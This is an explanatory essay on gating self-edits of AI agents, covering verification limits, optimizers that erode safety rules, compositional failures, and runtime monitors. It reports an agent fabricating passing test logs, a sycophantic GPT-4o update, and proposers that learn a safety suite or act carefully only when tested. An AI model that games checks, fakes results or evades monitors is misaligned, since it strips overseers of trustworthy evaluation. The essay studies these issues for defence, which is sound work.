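### Why a classifier eventually runs out of safe updates

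Tokens and permissions limit what an agent can do but leave its judgement untouched, and retraining the weights changes that judgement. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can keep approving weight updates forever without eventually approving a dangerous one. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the n-th update if it is unsafe, and aₙ the chance that it accepts the update if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

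1. **Bounded total risk.** δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite.
2. **Unlimited accepted improvements.** a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + … is infinite.

A gate that rejects every update meets the first condition, and one that accepts every update meets the second. The second condition depends on how many safe updates the gate accepts, and those updates need not improve the agent.

The theorem concerns classifiers, meaning gates that reduce each update to a set of measured features and accept it if the features fall in some region A. Its central assumption is overlap, which means that any set of feature values that safe updates can produce also turns up among unsafe ones. The argument then has four steps:

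1. Let R be how common a feature value is among safe updates divided by how common it is among unsafe ones. Then a is the average of R over all unsafe updates, with R counted as zero outside A.
2. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, gives a ≤ C × δ^β. Here β is a number between 0 and 1, and C depends on how much the two groups differ but not on the choice of A.
3. To keep the total risk finite, the gate lets δₙ shrink like 1/n^p, with p above 1.
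4. Then aₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^(pβ). If the groups overlap heavily enough, some valid β makes pβ greater than 1, and the total of the aₙ is finite too.

With p = 2 and β = 2/3, for example, the bound on aₙ shrinks like 1/n^(4/3), so the sum of these bounds never exceeds about 3.6 times a constant, however long the agent runs. To accept fewer unsafe updates, the gate has to shrink the region of updates it accepts, and it then rejects so many safe ones that improvement stops.

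Scrivens also calculates the limit for a fixed number of updates. The calculation assumes that the features of safe and unsafe updates follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart, and that the error rates δₙ total at most 1. The last column assumes a gate that makes no errors and accepts half of the safe updates.

| Number of updates | Error rate per update | Most safe updates a classifier can accept, on average | Error-free gate |
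|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.2 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 32.7 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 87.2 | 500,000 |

A total of 1 is a loose limit. If the shop allowed only 5% in total, as its error budget does, the best classifier would accept about one safe update in 100.

The theorem assumes that the two groups stay the same between updates, and Scrivens can extend it to changing groups only if the error rates shrink faster. It also assumes weights that vary continuously, so it may not apply to edits to prompts, notes, skills or code, which are most of the self-edits in published systems. The proof covers only error rates that shrink like a power of n. A slower schedule such as 1/(n ln² n) also has a finite sum, but the bound on a then has an infinite sum, and the best classifier might meet both conditions. Sengupta's error budget has almost exactly this form. The limit for a fixed number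 of updates still applies to such schedules.

### Eighteen classifiers that failed

In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens tested classifiers on a small neural network that steers a simulated robot around three circular obstacles. The network has 240 weights, and each update changes them at random. About 19% of these updates keep a safe network safe.

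Scrivens built three gates for this task. A fixed gate accepted 37% of unsafe updates and 42% of safe ones. A gate that retrained every 50 steps rejected everything after step 42, and one that adjusted its boundary accepted 9% of unsafe updates and 5% of safe ones. The other fifteen gates used standard types of classifier, trained on 1,000 labelled updates with the weights described in one of three ways. None met both conditions, including two deep networks that had classified every training example correctly.

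These failures are weaker evidence for the theorem than Scrivens suggests, because the fifteen standard classifiers kept the same threshold throughout. Any gate with a constant error rate accumulates unlimited risk, whether or not safe and unsafe updates overlap. To test the theorem, Scrivens needed to tighten the thresholds over time and check whether accepted updates dwindled.

The overlap assumption also doesn't hold for the classifiers that saw all 240 weights. On a fixed set of test scenarios, those weights determine whether the robot hits an obstacle, so no set of weights is both safe and unsafe. These classifiers failed either because 1,000 examples were too few to learn the boundary or because they were the wrong kind of classifier.

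Scrivens also tried three methods that, unlike the eighteen gates, ran the network being judged. When they could run every scenario in full, two of the three accepted dozens of safe updates and no unsafe ones. With only partial runs, all three made mistakes.

### Accepting only small changes around a safe version

Scrivens's alternative is to prove that every network close enough to a safe one is also safe. The distance between two networks is the ordinary straight-line distance, with one dimension for each weight. For the robot, the method works as follows:

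1. Run the current network through 100 fixed pairs of start and target points, and measure how close the robot comes to an obstacle. This margin m was 0.326.
2. Find a number L such that changing the weights by a distance d never shifts the robot's path by more than L × d. Scrivens used 44.57.
3. Accept an update only if it lies within a distance r = m/L of the current network, here 0.0073.

Inside this region, the path shifts by less than the margin of 44.57 × 0.0073, so the robot cannot reach an obstacle. Each check takes 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a full simulation. When updates reach the edge of the region, the developer runs the full check on a new network and draws another region around it.

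The drawback is that the region is tiny. With updates of the size the classifiers had faced, the gate accepted almost nothing. When Scrivens made the updates about 30 times smaller, the gate accepted all 500 with no errors. A gate that accepted everything would have done just as well in that run, so the method's advantage there was the proof.

This gate also makes a yes-or-no decision from a measured feature, the distance from the safe network. The theorem does not apply to it because no unsafe network lies within distance r of the safe one, so safe and unsafe updates do not overlap there. The same would be true of a classifier that used this distance. Whether the theorem applies depends on whether a gate's evidence can separate safe updates from unsafe ones, not on whether the gate is called a verifier or a classifier.

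### The safe region in language models

Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, using LoRA, a form of training that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones, in this case 147,456. All 50 of the random changes Scrivens tested inside the region were safe, as were 92 of the 100 tested outside it. The gate would have accepted 50 of these 142 safe changes, or 35%. That figure depends on how many changes Scrivens drew from each side. With 100 safe changes from inside the region, it would have been 52%.

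In this experiment, a model counted as "safe" if its perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting ordinary text, stayed below twice its value after the initial training. A model that had started writing phishing emails in fluent English could meet that standard. Scrivens also estimated L by trying 100 random directions and multiplying the result by five. With that estimate, the formula gives a radius of 97, which Scrivens capped at 2.53. The guarantee holds only if no untried direction is much worse than those 100.

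The next test used a closer approximation of safety on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion parameters. Over 200 training steps, 158 updates stayed inside the current region and needed no further check. At each of the other 42, Scrivens ran ten adversarial prompts, which the model passed every time, and then drew a new region. When Scrivens repeated the training with 50 prompts from five categories of attack, the model failed 20 of 49 full checks, and the final model counted as unsafe. Scrivens sees this as a sign that the method works with any safety check, but it also shows that passing the ten prompts was weak evidence of safety.

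The region may also have been too large. In the ten-prompt run, Scrivens calculated the radius from a margin of 1.0, apparently the full range of the score. In the 50-prompt run, a score of 0.98 counted as unsafe. By that standard, the margin should be less than 0.02 and the radius at least 50 times smaller.

Estimated constants have let unsafe updates through in one experiment. Scrivens added obstacles to a simulated robot arm and moved from region to region using estimated values of L. In one of five repetitions, the gate accepted six unsafe updates in 400 checks. Scrivens has also calculated L with a proof for networks of up to 17,408 weights, but the largest network's safe radius was 0.00003. For a transformer the size of Qwen-7B, the proved bound allows about two training steps. Scrivens says the main open problem is finding a practical way to compute the constants.

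The proof covers only the scenarios in the full check. A robot that is safe on 100 routes may hit an obstacle on a new one, and a language model that still refuses ten prompts may answer an eleventh. People still have to choose the prompts, and they may leave out an important one, as they could when sampling behaviour.

### Whether a test suite counts as a classifier

Scrivens regards red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, as the closest practical equivalent of the gates in the theorem. The comparison is fair for a suite of fixed size, because safe and unsafe candidates can produce the same test results.

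But the shop can run more conversations, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. It gives the k-th decision a share of its error budget proportional to 1/k², so later candidates need more clean runs. The millionth would need 607, and a candidate with a true harm rate of 0.2% would still pass 30% of the time. This chance of passing shrinks so slowly that the sum of the chances over all decisions grows without limit, while the total risk of accepting a candidate with a harm rate of 5% or more stays below 5%. The suite therefore meets both conditions, even though its error rates shrink like a power of k. The theorem does not apply because the amount of evidence grows with each decision.

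The calculation assumes that every conversation is new and that the conversations resemble real ones. If none of the simulated impostors uses a certain trick, a safe assistant and one that falls for the trick will produce the same results in any number of runs. *DoppelVet* (2026) found such pairs among the updates of self-evolving agents, where the agent's own checks gave identical evidence for a safe update and an unsafe one. Its method constructs an alternative that those checks cannot tell apart from the candidate, runs both from the same starting point, and compares their behaviour. Over ten rounds of self-updates, this cut the share of runs in which the agent got worse from 30.39% to 0.43%.

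The token rule protects the shop with less testing wherever a harm has to pass through the shop's code. The shop can require a token for every change of contact details and every refund above £50, and have a program check every state of a model of that small piece of code. The suite then only has to show that the real code matches the model and that the checks issue tokens to the right people. It can use most of its new conversations to test for harms that no token can stop, such as telling a stranger a customer's address.

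## What a passing suite does not show

Tokens stop only the harms that pass through the shop's code. To prevent other harms, the shop relies on sentences in the assistant's prompt. A clean run of the suite shows that those sentences, with the current model, prevented harm in the conversations the shop tested. It doesn't show how many of the sentences could fail before customers came to harm, or how two accepted edits behave together in an untested conversation. Both gaps remain even if the gate is honest, the test cases are fresh and the proposer isn't trying to cheat.

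### Losing a safeguard without any sign of harm

Suppose the shop protects email changes in two ways. The assistant sends a code to the phone on file, and it refers any request from an unfamiliar address to an employee. It gives accounts away in 0% of impostor conversations with both safeguards, 1% with either one alone, and 70% with neither. The shop's limit is 5%, so its margin, the number of safeguards that have to disappear before the harm rate exceeds the limit, is 2.

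Now the proposer deletes the referral rule because customers give up while they wait for an employee. The candidate completes more ordinary tasks, and its harm rate of 1% is well within the limit, so the gate adopts it. This is a masked deletion, because the phone code still blocks the harm and hides the loss of the referral rule. The margin has fallen to 1. If the proposer also deletes the phone code, or a new model follows the phone code instruction less reliably, impostors get in.

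A simple bound from So and colleagues shows why a gate rarely detects the harm a deletion adds. If the harm rate after the deletion is at most 5%, the deletion added at most 5% new harm. A gate whose batch contains four harm tasks (tasks with a trap in them) then has at most a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of detecting any of it. So and colleagues measured an average of 1.6% added harm, which four tasks would reveal about 6% of the time.

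### Harm with every combination of four safeguards

One of the two environments that So and colleagues used was AppWorld, where the agent's notes can contain another user's working password. The starting harness had four safeguards:

- Owner label: every note begins with the name of the user it belongs to.
- Credential match: the agent looks up the requester's own password and uses a noted one only if the two match.
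- Account check: after logging in, the agent confirms that the account is the requester's.
- Caution: the agent uses only the requester's credentials and never acts on somebody else's account.

They measured the harm rate for all 16 subsets of these safeguards, from all four to none, and called a subset protected if its harm rate was at most 5%. The main agent was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The last column gives the results for the same subsets with the weaker model Qwen3-30B.

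| Safeguards that remain | Number of subsets | Margin with DeepSeek | Harm rate with DeepSeek | Harm rate with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner label and credential match, with or without others | 4 | 2 | 0% | 0% to 13% |
| Owner label but no credential match | 4 | 1 | 0% | 0% to 13% |
| Credential match but no owner label | 4 | 1 | 1% to 3% | 30% to 60% |
| Neither | 4 | 0 | 6% to 69% | 33% to 60% |

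With DeepSeek, either the owner label or the credential match is enough on its own, and the margin is the number of those two that remain. The account check and the caution rule only reduce harm. The full harness would have a margin of 3 if the scoring program had not counted the account check itself as misuse. With Qwen3-30B, no single safeguard is enough. The margin therefore depends on both the harness and the model.

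### Deletions that pass by luck

So and colleagues ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of them, the proposed change in each round was to delete one randomly chosen safeguard. The gate compared the candidate and incumbent on a new batch, usually of 40 tasks, about four of them harm tasks. Most loops lasted up to eight rounds. Like planted faults in a suite, these deletions test the gate, but they do not show how often a real proposer would try to remove a safeguard.

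In AppWorld with DeepSeek, removing a safeguard made almost no difference to task success, so whether a deletion passed depended largely on chance. The greedy gate accepted 48% of deletions, while the paired gate, which uses McNemar's test, accepted 4%. After eight rounds, the greedy gate had left 5 of 6 harnesses unprotected, four of them with no safeguards. A simplified Self-Harness rule had left 2 of 6 unprotected, and the paired gate had left none.

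Greedy, paired and Self-Harness-style gates accepted 32 deletions that left the harness protected. In the 114 harm tasks run for those decisions, no candidate did any harm that its incumbent had avoided, so the batches contained no warning. The greedy gate accepted 63% of masked deletions, compared with 36% of edits that changed nothing, so a small apparent gain helped some of the deletions pass. The gain did not carry over to tasks that no gate had used, where the greedy gate's final harnesses solved 35.8% and the starting harness solved 40.0%.

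The paired gate did well because it rarely accepts small changes, but this protection weakens over time. When So and colleagues used a simulator to project the loops further, the paired gate left about one in five harnesses unprotected by round 64 and more than three in four by round 200.

### Deletions that pass because they help

A safeguard can also cost real task success, and a gate that measures success well will then approve its removal. So and colleagues describe the strength of that pressure with a single number,

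z = g × √n / σ,

where g is the average gain in success from the deletion, n is the number of tasks in the batch, and σ is the spread of the difference between the two versions from task to task. If z is near 0, luck decides. If z is well above 1.6, even a 5% significance test tends to accept.

Suppose a safeguard makes the agent fail on 10% of ordinary tasks, and deleting it breaks nothing. The paired test needs five wins without a loss, so the deletion passes 4% of the time with a batch of n = 20 tasks, 37% of the time with 40, and more than 99% of the time with 120. Larger batches make the usefulness test more accurate, which makes it more likely to approve the deletion, because the agent performs better on ordinary tasks without the safeguard.

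To test this, So and colleagues used their other environment, OpsSim, a simulated service in which the agent clears out old cache entries. Notes in the harm tasks suggest a shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. With only three steps per ticket, DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tickets with all four safeguards and 100% with none. One safeguard, asking the owner before deleting an entry, was enough on its own to prevent harm with DeepSeek, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The paired gate still accepted 15 of 20 proposals to remove it from the full set. The gate left 4 of 6 harnesses unprotected with DeepSeek, 3 of 6 with Luna and all 6 with Sol.

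With four steps per ticket, the safeguards did not reduce DeepSeek's performance. The researchers then added a drawback to asking the owner by having some owners never reply, and ran six loops per gate at each non-reply rate.

| Ordinary tasks lost by asking the owner | Unprotected with the greedy gate | Unprotected with the paired gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 3% | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
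| 8% | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| 15% | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 32% | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

At the 15% price, loops that used 20 tasks per decision kept all six harnesses protected, while loops that used 40 lost all six. So and colleagues predicted the direction of this reversal before running the experiment. Loops with 120 tasks lost 5 of 6 harnesses at prices of 3% and 8%, but this evidence is weaker because those batches reused tasks from a pool of 60 ordinary tasks. If each task had counted only once, 4 of the 10 acceptances would have become rejections.

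An error budget does not solve the problem either. In simulation, a threshold that shrinks each round cut the chance of an unprotected AppWorld harness after 200 rounds from 79% to almost nothing. In the three-step OpsSim, where deletion is rewarded, the chance fell only from 84% to 60%. The budget also blocked good edits. By round 64, an improvement of 27.5 points had a 4% chance of passing.

All of these loops used planted deletions. In 18 others, a DeepSeek proposer could rewrite the text freely and was told to make the harness cheaper. It seldom deleted a safeguard and instead loosened the wording. The gates accepted ten edits to safety text, which raised success on new tasks by an average of 7.5 points, and seven of the ten relaxed a check. One proposed rewrite told the agent to verify the account after login only when it was unsure who owned the note, so an agent that confidently trusted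 the wrong note would never run the check. When this was the only safeguard, the new wording led to misuse in 63% of runs, compared with 38% for the original.

### Why more harm tests do not restore the margin

One response is to test for harm more thoroughly. One gate in the study rejected any candidate that did harm on a task in the batch where the incumbent had not. Its batches showed new harm for 14 of the 18 deletions that exposed the harness, but for only 2 of the 29 masked deletions. A stricter gate ran every promising candidate through 120 additional harm tests. None of its six harnesses ended unprotected, but five had a margin of only 1.

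In a version of OpsSim where each kind of trap had exactly one safeguard against it, the larger audit's 120 tests led the gate to reject all 23 deletions that the greedy gate had accepted, and every harness kept all its safeguards. Where safeguards overlap, however, the candidate is safe when tested, and measuring its safety margin requires testing versions of the harness that nobody intends to use.

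### After a change of model

The margin starts to matter when something else changes, such as the model. So and colleagues took the final harnesses from 27 AppWorld loops and ran them with other models, as an operator might after a provider's update or to save money. Among harnesses that were still protected with DeepSeek, those from gates without a significance test misused credentials in 30% of runs with Qwen3-30B, and those from the paired gate in 0.4%. In one loop, a gate that checked every harm task in its batch had accepted three deletions in a row without any new harm, which left only the credential match. That harness misused credentials in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek and 57.5% with Qwen3-30B.

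Missing safeguards seem to explain Qwen3-30B's misuse of passwords better than its tendency to get stuck does. The model solves only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, and it ran out of steps in most runs with every harness, including the original, yet misuse varied with the safeguards. Misuse occurred in 2 of 200 runs with harnesses that kept the owner label and at least one other safeguard, in 9 of 40 with the label alone, and in 89 of 200 without the label. Qwen3-30B depends on the label, whereas DeepSeek can do without it if it has the credential match.

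The danger is mostly in switching to a weaker model. With GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the same comparison gave a gap of only 2.5 points. Strong models also behave well when rules are missing, so tests can fail to detect the omission. On τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, So and colleagues deleted the policy's instruction to ask for confirmation before changing a record, and DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. No gate that runs DeepSeek can detect that deletion, and a different model may need the instruction.

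Shang and colleagues froze the skills that had passed their gate and found that the skills also improved task success on four other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This does not show that safety carries over between models, because the study measured success, not harm. Advice on how to use a command line can help almost any model that reads it, but a rule protects only if the model obeys it when obeying is inconvenient.

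The safety suite therefore has to run again whenever the model changes, before customers use the new model. If the shop already expects to send simple questions to a cheaper model, it should also run the suite with that model for every edit.

### GEPA and an edit outside the safety rules

So and colleagues also ran the prompt optimizer GEPA, unmodified, three times on the AppWorld harness. GEPA acted as a greedy gate, scoring only task success and keeping a rewrite if it beat its parent on a batch of four tasks. Scores on the validation tasks rose by up to 22 points, but the final harnesses solved 35% to 45% of tasks GEPA had never used, about the same as the original's 40%.

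All three final harnesses kept the credential rules word for word, but two of them had rewritten the notes template so that each stored password came with an instruction to log in with it. DeepSeek followed the rules despite this instruction and caused no harm with any of the three harnesses. Qwen3-30B did not always follow them. It misused credentials in 2 and 5 of 40 runs with those two harnesses, and in none of 80 runs with the original harness.

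A language model that So and colleagues used to look for weakened safeguards did not help. It flagged 17 of GEPA's rewrites of the credential rules, but 13 of those had made a rule stricter, and it rated every safeguard in the two harmful harnesses as intact. The margin would not have changed either, because it counts only the safeguards on the list. The three runs had seven harmful episodes on a handful of tasks, and the researchers did not test which of the changed parts caused them. I think the result shows only that such an edit can occur.

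### Freezing safeguards, or removing them one at a time

So and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one resets the safety text to the parent's wording before every evaluation. In four loops with free rewriting, the final harnesses solved 72.5% of ordinary tasks on average, caused no harm with DeepSeek and misused credentials in 1.9% of runs with Qwen3-30B. In the three-step OpsSim, freezing only the rule about asking the owner kept all six harnesses protected and lowered task success by 5 points, but the operator has to know which rule matters. Behaviour can also change while the text stays frozen. One final harness had gained a tip, outside the frozen part, that discouraged "extra profile/account checks".

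The other remedy tests the candidate with planted faults. The gate removes one safeguard at a time, runs the remaining harness on 30 harm tasks, and accepts the candidate only if every reduced version stays within the limit. A candidate that is itself safe and passes this test without error has a margin of at least 2. The table compares the gates on six AppWorld loops each, all run with DeepSeek.

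| Gate | Additional harm tests | Unprotected harnesses | Average margin | Harm rate with Qwen3-30B | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | None | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Greedy, with a veto for new harm in the batch | About 4 per decision | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
| Greedy, with a 120-run audit | 120 per candidate | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| Greedy, with one safeguard removed at a time | 30 per safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
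| Paired | None | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

The paired gate does best here only because no deletion in AppWorld brought a real gain. In the three-step OpsSim, it lost 4 of 6 harnesses, while the gate that removes one safeguard at a time lost none. That second gate reduced task success by 35 points, because it required keeping three safeguards that interfere with the task.

The method also makes mistakes with 30 runs per check. A reduced version with a true harm rate of 10% still passes 18% of the time, and So and colleagues classified 4 of 22 decisions as wrong acceptances. The gate also tests only whether the remaining safeguards are sufficient, not whether each keeps its strength. It let the proposer weaken the credential match in all three loops with free rewriting.

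The shop has two email safeguards, and a version of the agent with only one of them has a harm rate of 1%. Such a version completes 59 conversations without harm only 55% of the time, but it passes the longer test, which allows up to 4 harms in 181 conversations, about 96% of the time. Testing each safeguard alone with the longer test takes 362 conversations per edit. That is practical for account theft, though not for every minor rule in the prompt. It would take even less work to move the phone code into the token system, where no edit to the prompt can remove it. This fits the recommendation by So and colleagues to keep safety-critical behaviour outside the part that the optimizer can edit.

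Their evidence covers two environments, each with one harm and four written safeguards, and they say they cannot estimate how often deployed optimizers erode safeguards. They registered 177 predictions before the relevant tests, of which 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Of the 14 tests behind the main claims, 7 held. In the other seven, three effects were smaller than predicted, two were larger, and two harm-checking gates protected less well than expected, but these misses do not overturn the claims. However, the researchers proposed the explanation by luck only after a second sample had failed to confirm their prediction that AppWorld deletions would bring real gains.

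### Edits that are safe alone and unsafe together

An agent can also become unsafe without losing any safeguard. Suppose one edit tells the shop's assistant to give the delivery company whatever information is stored with an order, which at present is an address and a parcel size. Another edit has the assistant store customers' delivery instructions with the order so that they don't have to repeat them, and some customers write where they hide a spare key. Either edit alone is harmless, but together they reveal where those keys are to anyone who can pass for the delivery company.

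In their study of such compositional failures, Zhang and colleagues tested pairs of edits to different parts of a harness. Existing methods generated the edits. ReasoningBank wrote the memories, GEPA the prompts, Voyager the skills and Alita the tools, all for an agent that ran on Qwen3-32B. Nobody designed any of the edits to do harm. For each request and each pair, the researchers ran four configurations:

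- 00, the original harness
- 10, with only one of the edits
- 01, with only the other
- 11, with both

A pair of edits was eligible only if the original agent was safe and each edit alone was safe and still let the agent do its task. An eligible pair counted as a failure if the agent with both edits violated the benchmark's safety rules and the record of the run showed that the behaviour appeared only with both edits active. Three edits give eight configurations, and a three-way failure requires that the seven with fewer than three edits all be acceptable.

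| Benchmark | Tests of a pair | Eligible | Failures | Eligible triples | Three-way failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | Too few | Not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

The 43 pairwise and 18 three-way failures show that approving each edit separately is not enough, and neither is testing every pair. The percentages are much weaker evidence. All 600 AgentDojo tests use variants of one request, to calculate a refund, and each combines the same evolved tool with one of ten memory or prompt edits, so all 22 failures involve that tool. Agent Security Bench is broader, with agents in ten professions, but its failure rate is low enough for chance to matter. An agent that did harm at random in 1.5% of runs, whatever its edits, would produce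 the pattern safe, safe, safe, unsafe in about 1.5% of eligible cases. Inspecting the records reduces this risk somewhat, but Zhang and colleagues do not report repeating the runs. They say they aimed to find out whether such failures occur, not how common they are in deployed systems.

Items of the same kind can also combine badly. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that individually benign experiences can together weaken an agent's safety boundary, and that an attacker can cause this deliberately. Safety can also weaken without an attacker. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* attributes the loss of safety after harmless tasks to stored experience that teaches the agent how to act and finish a task but never when to refrain. Reviewing such entries one at a time would not reveal the problem.

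### Checking combinations as they arise

Testing every combination in advance soon becomes impossible. Suppose a harness has n versions or entries in each of three parts: memory, prompts and skills, and tools. The number of ways to combine entries from at least two different parts is

3n² + n³.

With 10 entries in each part, there are 1,300 combinations, and with 50 there are 132,500. Each new entry adds n² + 2n more, which is 120 for n = 10 and 2,600 for n = 50. If the shop required 59 clean conversations for each combination, adding one entry to the smaller harness would take 7,080 conversations. The formula also leaves out combinations within one part, such as two notes in memory.

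Running the suite on the complete edited harness takes far less computation, but the suite's conversations activate only some of the combinations. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with SHE's method, 6 of the 22 AgentDojo failures remained.

The paper's own method leaves part of the checking until the agent is running. It keeps a map of entries that may interact, in which one link can join two or more entries. When an edit arrives, the system looks only at the part of the map near the change, proposes new combinations there, and uses a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to discard the implausible ones. A monitor then tracks which entries the agent is using for its current action. Once all the entries in a linked group are active, the monitor checks the action before it takes effect and blocks it if it is unsafe. In the shop's case, the check would come when the assistant is about to send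 the delivery company a note about a key.

The monitor let through 2 of the 22 failures on AgentDojo, none of the 2 on Agent-SafetyBench and 1 of the 19 on Agent Security Bench. These misses were at most 1.27% of eligible cases. The monitor checked between 20% and 34% of the agent's actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task. Checking every action added 81 to 140 seconds and missed one failure in total. On AgentDojo, the monitor let through 4 failures when it checked within two steps of the changed entry and 2 when it checked within three. Extending the radius to four steps still let through 2 and required many more checks.

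These are good results under favourable conditions. The checker used the same benchmark definition of harm that had identified the failures, whereas the shop would have to write a checker for harms it may not have thought of. With the monitor, the agent completed between 54.5% and 63.3% of the eligible tasks, slightly more than when every action was checked. The comparison has no figure for task success without any monitor, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall the monitoring caused. The shop could add a monitor like this, but it should still run the suite on the complete harness.

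### Two cases from large companies

People also combine edits, and two companies have described problems that resulted. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

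OpenAI had tested the combined model, and the results looked good in both its automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. But it had no test for sycophancy, and it launched the model although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. Testing edits together therefore only helps if the suite covers the harm that the combination produces. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its pre-release tests.

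The other case concerns code quality, not safety. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an instruction added to its coding agent's system prompt on 16 April 2026, to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal tests had found no regression, but in combination with other prompt changes, the instruction made the agent worse at coding. Anthropic removed it four days later.

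Anthropic's engineers found the effect by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. The company now runs a broad suite on each model separately for every change to that prompt, and still tests the prompt with single lines removed. Its engineers were looking for a line that was doing damage, but if the shop scored the same kind of runs for harm, it would also find lines whose removal causes harm.

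## How optimization against the gate weakens it

A broad suite finds more harm than a narrow one, provided that nobody has shaped the agent to fit it. A self-edit loop does shape the agent this way, because the proposer reads the failures and the gate keeps whatever passes. After a few hundred rounds, the agent is largely a product of its tests. Goodhart's law describes this result. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) quotes Marilyn Strathern's wording of the law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

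Consider the shop's 20 impostors. On the day an engineer writes them, a clean result is good evidence, because an assistant that checks identities will pass and one that doesn't will usually fail. After 200 rounds of selection, four other kinds of assistant can also get a clean result:

- one that has learned to spot these 20 stories
- one that does a kind of harm that none of the 20 impostors asks for
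- one whose edits broke the script that counts harms, or found a way around it
- one that is careful only when a conversation looks like a test

A handful of candidates may include none of these. A search through hundreds keeps any it finds, especially if skipping the real identity check lets the assistant finish more ordinary tasks. In their argument about teachability, Wang and colleagues describe a learner that satisfies a correction as a special case without changing its broader habits, which they call overfitting to the safety signal.

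### Learning the suite from its verdicts

Every verdict reveals something about the tests to the proposer. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, so verdicts on 200 candidates reveal at most 200 bits, the equivalent of 25 characters of text. A failed conversation returned in full carries thousands of characters. The gate in SHE returns the reason for each rejection, which makes bad edits faster to repair but also reveals what the gate checks. Even 200 yes-or-no answers can reveal which of 200 shortcuts the suite tests for. Once a gate has reused its tests, keeping them secret does not restore their independence, as Wei and colleagues point out, and neither does correcting for the number of comparisons.

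After the gate rejects the postcode rule, the proposer may learn to leave identity checks alone, as the shop wants. But it may learn only that the suite contains impostors who know the postcode, and write a rule that accepts an order number instead. Either lesson leads to fewer rejections.

### Two hundred candidates and a suite with a gap

The difference between these two lessons can be large. The following example uses assumed numbers, chosen to be easy to follow:

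- The proposer writes 200 candidates in ten batches of 20. All of them raise task success, so only the safety suite can stop them.
- In each batch, 4 candidates add one serious harm each, and 16 add none.
- The suite covers 90% of the harms that a proposer without knowledge of the suite would produce. It catches a covered harm every time, never catches an uncovered one, and never rejects a safe candidate.
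- If the proposer learns from the verdicts, the share of its four harmful ideas that the suite would catch falls by a fifth after each batch, from 90% to 72%, then 58%, and so on down to 12%.

A proposer that learns nothing produces 40 harmful candidates. The gate rejects 36 and adopts the 4 whose harm the suite does not cover, so 2.4% of the 164 accepted edits are harmful even without any learning or cheating. Chen and colleagues use the term "selection semantics" for this stage, in which repeatedly preferring locally successful updates determines which changes accumulate.

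If the proposer learns, the gate rejects only 16 candidates. The outcome then depends on what the proposer writes instead of the harmful edits it has stopped making.

| | No learning | Learns to avoid harm: safe edits take their place | Learns the suite: uncovered harms take their place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 36 | 16 | 16 |
| Accepted | 164 | 184 | 184 |
| Accepted with an uncovered harm | 4 | 4 | 24 |
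| Share of accepted edits | 2.4% | 2.2% | 13% |

The last two columns produce the same log, with rejections falling from about 4 in the first batch to fewer than 1 in the last, as they would if the proposer were becoming safer. But in the last column, 18% of the edits accepted in the final batch are harmful.

Better coverage helps much less when the proposer learns the suite. Raising coverage from 90% to 99% of harms would cut the share of harmful edits from 2.4% to 0.25% if the proposer didn't learn the suite, but only from 13% to 12% if it did. Slowing the learning from a fifth to a twentieth per batch would cut the share to 6.5%.

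The last column is based on the pessimistic assumption that every blocked shortcut has an equally useful substitute outside the suite. The example also assumes, optimistically, that the suite never misses a covered harm. The result depends most on the speed of learning, which is the input with the least evidence behind it.

### The agent that blinded its own detector

The clearest published case of an agent disabling its own check is a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. When its input grew very long, the model inside the agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one example, it produced a log of six passing unit tests that had never run. Sakana AI's account of the project, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, explains that such a log remains in the agent's input, so the agent later treated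 its code as having passed.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested whether the system could fix this fault in itself. The software wrote special markers into the log whenever a tool really ran. A separate program checked the model's own text for those markers, which would show that the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to one point for avoiding imitation, and up to one more if it also used tools in every call to the model. Each agent worked on only three programming tasks, because an agent with the fault was likely to show it on any of them.

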